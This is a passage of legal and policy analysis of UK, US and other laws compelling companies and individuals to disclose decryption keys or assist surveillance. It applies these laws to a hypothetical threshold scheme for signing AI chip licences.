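An operator has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask for a review, according to a Home Office consultation paper, *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024: codes of practice and notices regulations* (2024). The Home Secretary then has 180 days, starting on the day of the request, to decide. She must also decide within 30 days of receiving the later of the two reports from the Judicial Commissioner and the Technical Advisory Board.

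The Home Secretary can extend the 30-day period alone in exceptional circumstances, such as a terrorist attack or the appointment of a new Home Secretary, but not beyond the end of the 180-day period. To extend the 180-day period, she needs the agreement of both the operator and a Judicial Commissioner. The regulations set no deadline for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to approve her decision.

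### Companies in the same group

Section 19 of the 2024 Act, in force since 14 October 2024, makes it harder for a company to escape these duties by giving its key to a foreign affiliate. Under that section, a company whose system is entirely abroad counts as a telecommunications operator if another person uses the system to serve people in the UK. The section also allows the Home Secretary to give a TCN to one operator in order to secure the capability of another. She could, for instance, place duties on a British subsidiary so that its American parent can carry out warrants.

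The Home Office describes the wider definition as a precaution, meant to cover large companies with complex structures and not to bring in new companies. But the wording is broader than that, because "another person" need not belong to the same group. An independent foundation abroad that runs a key server for a British storage company might therefore be an operator itself, though punishing it would be difficult if it had no staff or assets in Britain. Splitting a key among subsidiaries of one company offers much less protection, because the state can put pressure on whichever subsidiary it can reach.

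### A redesign in 2027

Suppose a London company stores files for two million people and holds a decryption key that it can use alone. It plans to replace that key with a 3-of-5 threshold scheme on 1 September 2027. It would keep one share, give the other four to independent organisations abroad, and destroy the old key, so it could no longer decrypt anything by itself. The company has been under a notification notice since 2026 and has agreed with the Home Office that six months' warning is reasonable for a change of this size.

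| Date | Event | Position of the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The company reports its plan. | It may go on building the new system. |
| 15 March | The ten working days for the Home Office to ask for more information end. | Officials begin to consult it about a TCN. |
| 1 July | With a Judicial Commissioner's approval, the Home Secretary gives it a TCN to keep its ability to decrypt. | The notice binds it, and it has 28 days to ask for a review. |
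| 15 July | It asks for a review of the whole notice. | It need not comply with the notice, but it must not switch systems. |
| 1 September | The planned launch date passes. | It still has the old key and must answer warrants. |
| 1 November | The Commissioner and the Board deliver their reports. | The Home Secretary has 30 days to decide. |
| 30 November | The 30 days end. | In exceptional circumstances she can take longer. |
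| 10 January 2028 | The 180 days end. | She can extend the review only if the company and a Commissioner agree. |

If the Home Secretary confirms the notice and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner approves it, the company must keep a way to decrypt the files. The notice will run until 30 June 2029, and the Home Secretary can renew it.

The result depends on the early warning. If the company had been free to launch in secret on 1 September and destroy the old key, the new system would already have been running when the government began its consultation. A request for review would then have kept the threshold scheme in place. The government would have had to argue that it was reasonably practicable for the company to rebuild its access, which is harder than arguing that the company should keep a key it already has.

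The company could also try to finish switching systems before the TCN arrives, since consultation alone doesn't prevent it from making changes. But if it switched in April, one month after reporting the change instead of the required six, it would probably breach the notification notice, and the Home Secretary could seek an injunction to stop the switch.

With chip licences, the British institute in the five-keyholder example serves too few people to have any relevant change to report, but the freeze has no such exemption for small operators. If the institute were an operator and asked for a review of a national security notice ordering it to sign licences, it could refuse to sign for up to 180 days. Meanwhile, it could not destroy its share or transfer it abroad, provided the signing service counted as part of a telecommunication system. If licences lasted only days, the delay would help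 the other signatories, because the government could not quickly obtain the institute's signature through the notice.

### Objections and the Home Office's reply

In *The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Bill*, the trade association techUK objected that the Home Secretary could issue a notification notice without a judge's approval. Its members feared that such notices, combined with the freeze, would give the government a "de facto power to indefinitely veto" changes to products. The Home Office responds in the code that a notification notice only gives the government time to assess a change and cannot block it.

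That is true of the notification notice by itself, but the government can use the warning to stop a redesign, as the timeline shows. "Indefinitely" is too strong for a single review, because the operator can refuse to extend it beyond 180 days. But the Act keeps the freeze in place until the Home Secretary has reviewed the notice, and it has no provision for what happens if she misses her deadline. A lasting veto would require a confirmed and renewed TCN.

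Other critics worried about security. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its *Written Evidence Submission on the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 Regulations* (2025) that the list of relevant changes was so long that companies might put off non-urgent improvements whose absence would eventually create a risk. It also complained that the freeze left operators in "purgatory", bound in practice by a notice that the review might overturn. It asked the government to limit the freeze to changes with significant or highly critical effects, and to promise not to obstruct a company that wanted to close a service.

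The Home Office can point to the exemption for software repairs, and the code says that routine security patches may continue during a review. This answers the most alarming version of the objection, that a company would have to leave a known security hole open while officials deliberate. But neither provision helps a company that wants to remove a weakness in a system's design. A single key that opens two million people's files is such a weakness even if the software has no bugs, and replacing it with a threshold scheme changes how the system is meant to work.

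The Home Office answered the complaint about vague wording in its *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024: Response to consultation* (2025). It said it had kept "relevant change" and "reasonable time" "deliberately broad" because the companies concerned vary so much, and that each operator could settle the specifics in private before receiving a notice. The final code refers to changes that "materially" affect lawful access, where the draft the Center criticised had said "negatively". But the freeze still covers any negative effect, however small, and the code contains no promise about closing services.

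### What is known of its use

The Home Secretary's power to issue notification notices and the freeze both took effect on 20 June 2025. The Home Office wrote in its consultation paper that it expected to give them to "a very small number" of operators. No recipient is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that the power has not been used, because the Home Office does not publish the names of companies under any of these notices and the companies are not allowed to name themselves.

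## Key disclosure orders against individuals

The British notices described so far go to communications companies, but Part III of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA) lets the police and other authorities order any person to make encrypted data readable or hand over the key. Part III came into force only in October 2007, according to Open Rights Group's *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000/Part III*.

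The order, known as a section 49 notice, covers "protected information", which is electronic data that nobody can readily open or read without a key. The authority must have obtained the data lawfully or expect to do so. Police who seize a locked laptop can serve a notice on its owner or on anyone else they reasonably believe has the key.

### Who can authorise a notice

A notice must be necessary for national security, for preventing or detecting crime, for the economic well-being of the United Kingdom, or for a public authority to carry out its statutory functions effectively. It must also be proportionate, and the authority must have no other reasonably practicable way to read the data.

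Who gives permission depends on how the authority obtained the data. Schedule 2 to the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* sets out the main routes:

| How the authority obtained the data | Who can permit the notice |
|---|---|
| Under a warrant from a minister | The Secretary of State |
| Under a warrant from a judge or magistrate | Anyone holding a judicial office that could have issued the warrant |
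| By an intelligence service without a warrant | The Secretary of State |
| By the police, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority or the armed forces, using a statutory power that needs no warrant | A senior officer of the same body |
| By the police from a volunteer, without using a statutory power | A judge (in England and Wales, a Circuit judge) |

In the police, the senior officer must normally be a superintendent or above. The Home Office's *Investigation of Protected Electronic Information* (2018), the code of practice for Part III, also requires prior written advice from the National Technical Assistance Centre (NTAC), a government unit specialising in decryption, or another approved public body.

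### Readable data or the key

A person who has both the data and the means to read it can normally choose whether to hand over the readable data or the key. If several keys would work, they can choose which to give. The code allows them to give a session key, a temporary key that opens a single exchange of messages, instead of their long-term key if it works as well for the data in question.

The authority can insist on the key itself only with a special direction under section 51. In a police case, a chief officer must give or approve the direction. There must be special circumstances in which handing over only readable data would defeat the purpose of the notice. The code's examples include a recipient whom the police suspect of a crime and one who has already handed over an incomplete set of files. The person giving the direction must also consider what else the key opens and whether handing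 it over would harm the recipient's business.

The authority must then store the key securely, make as few copies as possible and destroy them when it no longer needs the key to read the data. If it breaks these rules and causes a loss, the person who disclosed the key can sue.

### Refusal and tipping off

Under section 53, anyone who knowingly fails to make the required disclosure can go to prison for up to two years, or up to five if the notice was issued on national security grounds or relates to indecent images of children. The court can impose a fine as well or instead.

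A notice is secret only if it includes a secrecy requirement. The authority can add one if the police, the National Crime Agency, the tax authority or an intelligence service holds the data or is likely to obtain it, and if it is reasonable to keep the means of obtaining it secret from a particular person. Breaking the requirement carries up to five years in prison under section 54, so in an ordinary criminal case a keyholder risks a longer sentence for telling its partners about a secret notice than for refusing to obey it.

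The recipient can consult a lawyer about the notice. They also have a defence if software designed to detect a compromised key raised the alarm automatically and they could not reasonably have been expected to prevent this. The code allows the recipient to revoke a key after disclosing it, provided they do not reveal why. In a shared system, an unexplained request for a new share might be the only warning the other holders receive.

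### How often the authorities use the power

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office's *Annual Report 2018* described use of the power as infrequent and recorded 66 approvals by NTAC that year. By comparison, the office's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) counted 3,058 authorisations for targeted interception in 2024. NTAC gives its approval before a notice is served, so fewer than 66 people may have received one in 2018. The figure also does not show how many people refused to comply or were convicted.

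An earlier official count, by the Chief Surveillance Commissioner, who then oversaw the power, did cover refusals. Authorities served 15 notices in the year to March 2009, and 11 recipients did not comply. Prosecutors charged seven people, and courts convicted two. The sample is too small and too old to estimate today's refusal rate, but it suggests that the threat of prison often fails to produce the data.

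### *R v S and A* and self-incrimination

The Court of Appeal's *S & Anor, R v* (2008), usually called *R v S and A*, is the leading British case on whether such a notice forces suspects to incriminate themselves. In 2007 a terrorism suspect known as H was living in Leicester under a control order, which restricted his movements. Prosecutors alleged that S and A had conspired to move him to a secret address in Sheffield. Police entered that address and found S alone in a room with a computer, on which someone appeared to have typed part of the key to an encrypted file. They later seized an encrypted disc from A's home.

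In early 2008 the police served notices on both men, who refused to hand over their keys. They were charged under section 53 and argued that the notices violated the privilege against self-incrimination and their right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The Court of Appeal rejected the argument. It compared the encrypted data to a locked drawer that the police already lawfully held. It reasoned that the contents existed independently of the suspect's will, and so did the key, even if only the suspect remembered it. The judges accepted that *knowing* the key could be incriminating, because it could link a suspect to illegal files. But knowing the key would be incriminating only if the files were, and the trial judge could then exclude evidence of how the police had opened them. The judges therefore thought the privilege against self-incrimination barely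 applied, and that any interference with it was proportionate.

The court relied partly on judicial oversight, and wrote that no one could give a notice without a judge's permission. But Schedule 2 allows a police superintendent to authorise some notices, and the court's reasoning is less secure for those.

The judgment is even less help to a keyholder whom nobody suspects of a crime, because the privilege only protects people from incriminating themselves. An honest trustee who holds a share of someone else's key has nothing incriminating to disclose, and could not use the privilege to protect the other holders.

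### Holding one decryption share of five

Section 56 defines a key as any key, code, password, algorithm or other data whose use, "with or without other keys", allows access to electronic data or helps to make it readable. A single share of a decryption key appears to fit this definition. The words "with or without other keys" make it difficult for a holder to object that one share reveals nothing by itself, and the code of practice expressly includes "split-keys". The code suggests serving notices on enough holders to open the data, or on one holder who undertakes to ask the others for help.

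A holder of one share also loses the usual choice between giving readable data and giving the key. Under section 50(3), a person who cannot read the data without a key they do not have must disclose any key they do have. The Act requires a special direction only where the notice states that it can be met only by disclosing a key. On a literal reading, the police could therefore obtain a share without the chief officer's approval they would need to take a whole key from someone able to decrypt alone. The code is more protective. It requires a direction before any notice can require a key, and the difficulty of bringing split-key holders together can be a reason to give that direction.

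Suppose the police seize an archive that any three of five keyholders can decrypt together, and only one keyholder is in Britain. That person can argue that a notice would be pointless and therefore disproportionate, because the code requires a realistic prospect of benefit. The argument fails if the police have already obtained two of the other key shares elsewhere.

The contracts between the holders also affect who possesses a key. Under section 56, a person possesses a key if they have an immediate right to have someone supply it to them. A company that keeps one of five shares and gives the other four to foreign trustees may still legally possess all five if it can recall them on demand. To avoid this, the company would have to give the trustees a real right to refuse.

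### Holding one signing share of five

Section 49(9) of the *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (RIPA) exempts a key from disclosure if its holder intends it only for generating electronic signatures and nobody has used it for anything else. RIPA defines an electronic signature as data that helps establish where other data came from or whether anyone has altered it. The signature on a chip licence does this, because the chip uses it to check that the licence came from the authorised keyholders. One holder's fragment of a joint signature probably also qualifies, since the definition covers anything used to "facilitate" the check.

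Even without the exemption, Part III would be poorly suited to obtaining a chip licence. A notice must concern data that the authority has or expects to get, and its purpose must be to make that data readable, whereas signing a licence starts a machine. In the five-keyholder example, the British institute could therefore probably resist a Part III demand for its signing share or a signature, but a national security notice might still apply to it if it counted as a telecommunications operator.

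The exemption has weaknesses that a careful keyholder would plan for:

- **Mixed use.** If the institute once used its signing key to decrypt a file, the key would no longer qualify. Separate keys for signing and decryption avoid this.
- **The password protecting the share.** Suppose police seize an encrypted backup of the share and demand the password. The password generates no signatures, so they could argue that it falls outside the exemption. The institute could reply that opening the backup would disclose the signing key by another route. The Act does not settle the point.
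- **Use of the key.** Section 49(9) prevents forced disclosure of a signing key but does not mention forced use. If a company could open a seized device by signing altered firmware, the police could argue that it had the means to make the data readable and must do so. That argument would not extend to signing a licence merely to make a chip run.

### Forgetting the key, or never having it

The prosecution must prove that the defendant had the key at some time, but circumstantial evidence may be enough to obtain a notice. In one case, a man had indecent images on his computer and also had encrypted memory sticks. A lower court refused permission for a notice because nothing showed that he had the key. In 2011 the High Court allowed the police's appeal, holding that the circumstances in which the police found the sticks supported an inference that he might know the key.

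Once the prosecution proves that the defendant had the key before the notice, section 53 presumes that they still had it afterwards. A defendant who claims to have forgotten the key must point to enough evidence, such as a long gap since they last opened the file, to make this a real issue. Simply saying they forgot may not be enough. If they raise a real issue, the prosecution must disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

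Someone who has lost or destroyed a key can still receive a notice. Under section 50(8), they must disclose any information they have that would help find the key or read the data. For someone who used to hold a share of a key, this could mean naming the people who hold the other shares or saying where a backup is.

The Act gives a defence to someone who could not reasonably meet the deadline, but only if they made the disclosure as soon as they could afterwards. This defence fits poorly when a share is kept in a hardware module that can never release it. The holder could argue that a person does not "knowingly fail" to do something impossible, or could offer the module itself.

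### Why an individual is easier to press

Individuals are in a weaker position than companies, which cannot be imprisoned and usually have lawyers, money and a public reputation that make a dispute difficult for the government. An individual may receive a notice after an arrest and face prison for refusing to comply. Part III has no equivalent of the review that suspends a technical capability notice, so a person who thinks a notice is unlawful may have to refuse it and defend themselves against prosecution.

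The code is also more lenient toward companies. Authorities should normally consult a company before serving a notice and discuss the effect on its business and security. If they want a key from a financial firm, they must first notify the regulator. Under the code, demands for keys themselves are expected to fall mainly on individuals under investigation.

If several people in a company have the key, the notice must normally go to a senior officer. This protects junior engineers unless serving the senior officer would defeat the notice's purpose, for example because that officer is a suspect. An organisation can reduce the risk by requiring two or more employees to approve each use of its share, so that pressuring one of them is not enough to use the share.

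### Similar offences elsewhere

Other countries also punish people who refuse to help investigators read data:

| Law | Who can receive the demand | What they must do | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 3LA of the Crimes Act 1914 | A suspect, or a device's owner, user or system administrator, among others, if they know how to get in | Give reasonable and necessary information or assistance, on a magistrate's order | 5 years, or 10 in serious cases |
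| France, article 434-15-2 of the Penal Code | Anyone who knows the secret "decryption convention" of a tool probably used for a crime | Hand it over or use it | 3 years, or 5 if compliance could have prevented a crime or limited its effects |
| India, section 69 of the Information Technology Act 2000 | A subscriber, an intermediary or the person in charge of a computer | Give technical assistance, including decryption | 7 years |
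| Hong Kong, rules under Article 43 of the National Security Law, as amended in 2026 | Suspects in national security cases and certain people connected with a device | Give the password or other help with decryption | 1 year |

The Australian duty to give "assistance" is wider than the British duty to disclose, but its purpose is still access to data on a computer or storage device. It would not naturally cover the Australian university's signature on a chip licence. Australia has a separate regime for technology companies.

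In France, the Constitutional Council upheld the offence in 2018 because the data already exists independently of the suspect's will, which is much the same reason the Court of Appeal gave in London. In 2022 the Court of Cassation defined a decryption convention as software or other information that makes encrypted data readable. Someone in France who holds one decryption share could argue that the share alone does not make the data readable. The British definition largely rules out that argument. A key used only for signing seems to fall outside the French offence.

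India's law lets the government issue these orders without prior approval from a judge. The permitted grounds include national security, public order and the investigation of any offence.

### The American privilege and its exception

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves. Proskauer's *UK Court Parts with US Court Regarding Compelled Disclosure of Encryption Keys* (2008) contrasted *R v S and A* with *In re Boucher*, in which a federal magistrate judge in Vermont had ruled for the suspect in 2007. A district judge reversed that ruling in 2009 and ordered Boucher to produce a readable copy of his drive, because border agents had already seen some of its files.

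The reversal rested on the "foregone conclusion" exception, which the Supreme Court had developed for paper documents in *Fisher v. United States* (1976). Handing over a document implicitly confirms that it exists, that the person has it and that it is genuine. If the government already knows all this, it learns almost nothing new from the act, and the privilege does not apply.

US state courts disagree about what the government must already know when it demands a password. The highest courts of Massachusetts (2019), New Jersey (2020) and Illinois (2023) asked whether the government could show that the suspect knew the password, and Massachusetts required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Indiana's Supreme Court (2020) asked whether the government already knew which files were on the phone, which is much harder to show. Pennsylvania's (2019) held that the foregone-conclusion exception to the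 privilege against self-incrimination did not apply to memorized passwords. The US Supreme Court declined to review the New Jersey decision in 2021.

A person who loses this argument can be jailed for contempt of court, in principle until they comply. Francis Rawls, a former police officer who said he had forgotten his passwords, spent more than four years in custody before a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that he could be held for no more than 18 months.

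The two American keyholders in the five-keyholder example would gain little from the Fifth Amendment. Its privilege against self-incrimination does not cover companies, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps company records cannot refuse to produce them on the ground that doing so would be self-incriminating. A court might treat a company's stored key the same way. An employee would have a better argument for withholding a password that exists only in their memory, but prosecutors could answer it by granting immunity.

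## United States: Section 702 directives and gag orders

Since 2008, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has allowed the US government to order communications companies to help it collect foreigners' messages, in secret and without a warrant for each target. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not renew it, but the orders the government had already issued still bind the companies that received them.

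The FBI has a narrower power, the national security letter, which can only obtain records. It matters to keyholders mainly because it comes with a gag order, and American courts have spent two decades deciding the limits of such orders.

### From certification to directive

Under the text of Section 702 that congress.wiki reproduces, surveillance began with a yearly approval and ended with demands to individual companies:

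1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, sent a sworn certification to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. With it they submitted procedures for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans and searching the results.
2. The court, which works largely in secret, had 30 days to check these documents against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. It could approve the surveillance for up to a year.
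3. The two officials sent written orders, called directives, to the companies whose help they needed.
4. The agencies gave each company the email addresses, phone numbers or other identifiers of the people they wanted to watch.

In an emergency, the officials could start collecting first and send the certification up to seven days later.

The targets had to be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believed to be outside the United States. The court approved the procedures but not the individual targets. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

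A directive required a company to immediately provide "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition". The company had to protect the secrecy of the collection and disturb the target's service as little as possible. The government paid the company at the prevailing rate, and nobody could sue the company for helping.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order* (2022) quotes part of a directive. The government addressed it to a company, whose name is redacted, and to the company's affiliates, subsidiaries, officers, employees and agents. The government would identify targets "from time to time", so one directive could support any number of later demands. As in Britain, dividing a key among subsidiaries would give little protection.

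### Challenging or refusing a directive

A company could ask the surveillance court to change or cancel a directive. A judge had five days after receiving the case to reject a frivolous challenge, and 30 days to decide a serious one. The judge could extend these limits for good cause. The government could show the judge classified evidence that the company never saw.

Unlike a British request for review, a challenge did not suspend the directive, so the company had to comply unless the court ruled in its favour.

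But the statute set no penalty for ignoring a directive. The Attorney General first had to ask the court to order compliance, and the judge had 30 days to rule. A company could be held in contempt only if it disobeyed the court's order. A company willing to wait for the government to sue could therefore get a ruling before it faced punishment. Either side could appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

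### Yahoo's refusal

Yahoo refused to comply with directives issued under an earlier law, the Protect America Act. Congress passed this temporary statute in August 2007, and it let the Attorney General authorise surveillance of people abroad for up to a year at a time. The government served the directives on Yahoo that autumn and in November asked the surveillance court to compel it to comply.

Yahoo argued that the directives violated the Fourth Amendment because they required it to hand over customers' communications without a warrant. The Act expired in February 2008, while the case was pending. The court held that it could still enforce directives issued under the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026).

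In April 2008 the court ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo appealed, but the courts refused to suspend the order in the meantime. The government then asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, which would have totaled about $26 million after four weeks. Yahoo began to comply in May, before the court had imposed any fine.

The Court of Review ruled against Yahoo in August. It held that the government does not need a warrant to collect foreign intelligence from people it reasonably believes to be abroad, and that the safeguards in this case made the surveillance reasonable.

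The court published its ruling in January 2009 without naming Yahoo. The company could not identify itself as the challenger until 2013, and the public learned of the proposed fine only in 2014, when the government released more of the file. Yahoo had delayed the surveillance for about six months, but its users did not know about the dispute. A smaller keyholder might have given in at the first mention of a fine.

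### The company that won in 2022

Section 702 applied only to an "electronic communication service provider". Until 2024, that term covered telecommunications carriers, services that let users send or receive messages, public computing and storage services, and other communication services with access to messages. It also covered the officers, employees and agents of these companies.

In 2022 a company persuaded the surveillance court that one of its services fell outside this definition. The published ruling conceals what the service was but shows much of Judge Rudolph Contreras's reasoning. He held that a company's status depends on the particular service the government wants help with. A company that is a communications provider when it runs an email system may not be one when it sells something else.

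The judge distinguished services that let people communicate from products people use with those services. Courts had held, for example, that a mobile phone is not itself a communication service. He also read the category of "other" communication services narrowly, because Congress had listed it after more specific ones.

The government argued that it needed the company's help to obtain "critical foreign intelligence". Contreras replied that only Congress could widen the law, and changed the directive to exclude the disputed service. The Court of Review agreed with him.

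### The wider definition of 2024

In April 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act widened the law to cover any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists four exceptions: public accommodations (such as hotels), dwellings, community facilities, and food service establishments. The Act also added "custodians" to the officers, employees and agents whom a directive could bind.

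The government has never officially named the kind of business it had in mind, but press reports identified it as data centres, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026). Some data centres rent space, power and cooling to customers who run their own servers. The owners of these centres have physical access to the servers that handle messages, though they may never handle any messages themselves.

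Critics warned that the wording could force coffee shops and landlords to help with surveillance. The exceptions cover coffee shops and the landlords of homes, but not the landlord of an office building, who may have access to the tenants' network equipment. ZwillGen, the law firm founded by the lawyer who had represented Yahoo, warned that "custodian" in an earlier House version could include storage companies and even cleaners, and that the bill would restore a broad duty to assist that Congress had rejected in 2008.

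Supporters of the new definition said they had a much narrower purpose. In the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024), the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote that the government would use the definition "exclusively" for the type of service in the 2022 case, and that the number of companies involved was "extremely small". The Justice Department promised to give Congress a classified list of those companies and to report every six months on how it used the definition.

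These assurances are weaker than the statute. A committee's explanation may influence a judge who finds the wording unclear, but it cannot add an exception that Congress left out. The Biden administration promised to keep to the narrow purpose, but an expert told CyberScoop in April 2026 that the Trump administration had made no such promise. The Record reported that the Senate's version of the annual intelligence bill would have clarified the definition, but the change never became law.

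The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, from Senator Wyden's office, would repeal the wider definition altogether. It would also require the surveillance court to supervise demands for technical assistance, according to a summary from Senator Lee's office. At present, a judge is likely to consider what a company must build or change only if the company objects.

### Expiry in June 2026

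Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date each time it renewed the law. The 2024 Act set the date at 20 April 2026, and Congress later moved it to 12 June. In early June another extension failed a procedural vote in the Senate when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law expired the next day.

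Collection continued under transitional rules, which keep any order, authorisation or directive in effect on 12 June valid until its expiry date. The surveillance court reportedly approved the latest certification in March 2026 but has not published its order. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns to reform the law, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

The Congressional Research Service found little legal basis for companies to stop cooperating once the statute expired, as some commentators had suggested they might. The companies keep their immunity from lawsuits and can still challenge a directive, and the court can still order them to comply and punish them for contempt. The 2008 ruling against Yahoo also supports this conclusion, because the court enforced directives under a law that had already expired.

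A company that had received no directive by 12 June is in a stronger position, because it can argue that the transitional rules preserve existing directives but do not allow new ones. The government could reply that the March authorisation is still in force and includes the power to issue directives.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after the authorisation ends. It will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Under FISA, the court can also require companies to help carry out such an order, so they would still have to assist with individual cases.

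### The attempt to renew it

After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before the new members took their seats in January. Republican senator Mike Rounds proposed attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026).

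Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly and warned that the next Congress would produce "a very different 702". The Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress that delay would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad.

On 12 November, the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal of Section 702 out of the defence bill (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). They wanted Congress to debate a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications. Democratic senator Ron Wyden also opposed a renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge that real reform had never felt so close (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026).

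As of 18 November, negotiators from the two houses had not agreed on whether to include Section 702 in the defence bill. Congress had still not restored the law when *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* appeared on 4 December. The dispute was mostly about how the FBI searches data it already has. Requiring a warrant for those searches would not reduce what the government can make a company do.

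### National security letters

A national security letter is a written demand that the FBI can send without a judge's approval. With the version for communications companies, the FBI can get customer records, such as a subscriber's name, address, length of service and call billing records. It cannot get the content of messages, and the statute does not let it demand a key or a signature. If a company refuses, the government can ask a court to enforce the letter.

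The FBI can forbid the recipient to mention the letter if a senior official certifies that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The recipient may tell a lawyer and anyone whose help it needs to comply, but the order then covers them too. Someone who knowingly breaks the gag order to obstruct an investigation can go to prison for up to five years.

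Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter from the FBI in 2004 and challenged it in court as "John Doe". The FBI eventually dropped its demand for records but kept the gag. Merrill could not identify himself as the recipient until 2010, and a judge ended the rest of the gag only in 2015. Merrill then revealed that the FBI had interpreted its power broadly enough to ask for a customer's complete web browsing history and records of online purchases, which the gag had kept hidden.

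Merrill's case did change the procedure. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that when a recipient objects to a gag, the government must start the court case and justify the gag. Congress adopted a similar rule in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which gives the government 30 days to apply to a court after the recipient asks for a review. The gag remains in force while the judge decides.

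The phone company CREDO Mobile and the internet company Cloudflare argued that even this system violated the First Amendment right to free speech. A federal judge in California had found the older version of the law unconstitutional in 2013, but the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the revised version in 2017. The appeals court applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, but held that national security justified the restriction and that the opportunities for review made it narrow enough.

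The litigation gave recipients a better way to challenge a gag order, but not a right to speak before a court rules. This delay matters more to a chip keyholder than to an internet company. If a licence lasted a week and a court took a few months to lift the gag, the licence would have expired before the keyholder could tell the other signatories.

### What companies may publish

The 2015 Act lets companies publish approximate numbers of the secret demands they receive. A company can report every six months in bands of 1,000, 500 or 250, but must use wider bands to separate types of demand. It can instead publish one annual total in bands of 100. The lowest band starts at zero, so a company that reports "0–99" may have received one demand or dozens.

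Under the two most detailed options, a company must wait six months before reporting FISA orders and directives. The wait is 540 days if the order concerns a product or service for which the company has never received one. A new signing service for AI chips could fall under this longer delay.

Twitter sued the government in 2014 for the right to publish exact figures for the second half of 2013. The same western appeals court ruled against it in 2023, finding that exact numbers could help foreign adversaries learn which services the government was watching. In January 2024, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

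Published totals can show that a large company receives more demands than it used to, but they would not reveal an individual forced signature. Some companies instead publish a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it if they receive one.

### Could a directive produce a chip licence?

In the five-keyholder example, the American cloud operator is clearly a communications provider when it stores customers' files or carries their messages. The American chip maker's status is less clear. Contreras's distinction between services and products would have helped a company that only sells hardware. But under the 2024 definition, the government could argue that a chip maker with remote access to its customers' servers provides a service and has access to equipment that stores communications.

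The law's purpose is a much greater obstacle, because a directive can require only the help needed to acquire foreign intelligence. Information about a foreign laboratory's AI weapons programme would qualify as foreign intelligence, but signing a licence that lets the laboratory's chips run would not obtain it. Refusing a licence would stop the chips without collecting anything, and would conflict with the duty to interfere as little as possible with the target's service.

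The government might want the chips for its own intelligence work, such as running a model that translates intercepted messages. The agencies would do that work after acquiring the messages, so a signature to start the chips would still not be necessary for the acquisition.

A directive could require a keyholder to sign a licence in a more unusual case. Suppose a foreign target's conversations with an AI system are stored encrypted, and only a processor with a current licence can decrypt them. If the agencies had no other way to read the conversations, signing the licence might count as necessary "assistance". A separate part of FISA, which protects companies from lawsuits, defines assistance in similarly broad terms, as including information, facilities "or another form of assistance" (text on govinfo, the government's publishing site). Section 702 has no exception like the British one for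 keys used only for signatures.

Even so, the company could rely on the 2022 ruling. Contreras tied the duty to assist to the service that makes a company a communications provider, and noted that an earlier order from the court did not support compelling unrelated help. A cloud operator could argue that it signs chip licences under a safety agreement rather than as part of its storage business. The argument would be weaker if the same staff and systems handled both licensing and storage.

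Orders to sign firmware are a more realistic danger. If altered firmware could copy a target's messages from a chip, the government could argue that signing it was necessary to acquire them. The same firmware might also skip the licence check. The court would have reason to reject that change if the collection worked without it, but a judge would notice this only by understanding the code.

A directive is also a more natural way to reach decryption keys. If the American cloud operator held one share of a key protecting a foreign target's files, using it could count as necessary assistance. The government could try to obtain a second share from the American chip maker, but the third would have to come from a holder in Britain, France or Australia.

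The American operator could weaken that protection through its contracts. If the French foundation held its share on the operator's behalf, the government could claim that the definition covered the foundation as the operator's "agent" or "custodian", though it would have trouble enforcing a directive abroad. If the operator had a contractual right to recall the share, the risk would be the same as under the British key disclosure law, because the government could order the operator to use that right.

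## United States: court orders against Lavabit and Apple

Section 702 serves foreign intelligence. In criminal cases, American investigators usually ask a judge to order a company to help. In 2013 a court ordered the email company Lavabit to hand over the keys that protected all its customers' traffic, because the FBI wanted information about one customer. Lavabit complied and then closed. In 2016 another court ordered Apple to write and sign a program that would help the FBI open one iPhone, which meant using its signing key without handing it over. The FBI got into the iPhone without Apple, and no American appeals court has decided whether a judge can force a company to sign a program.

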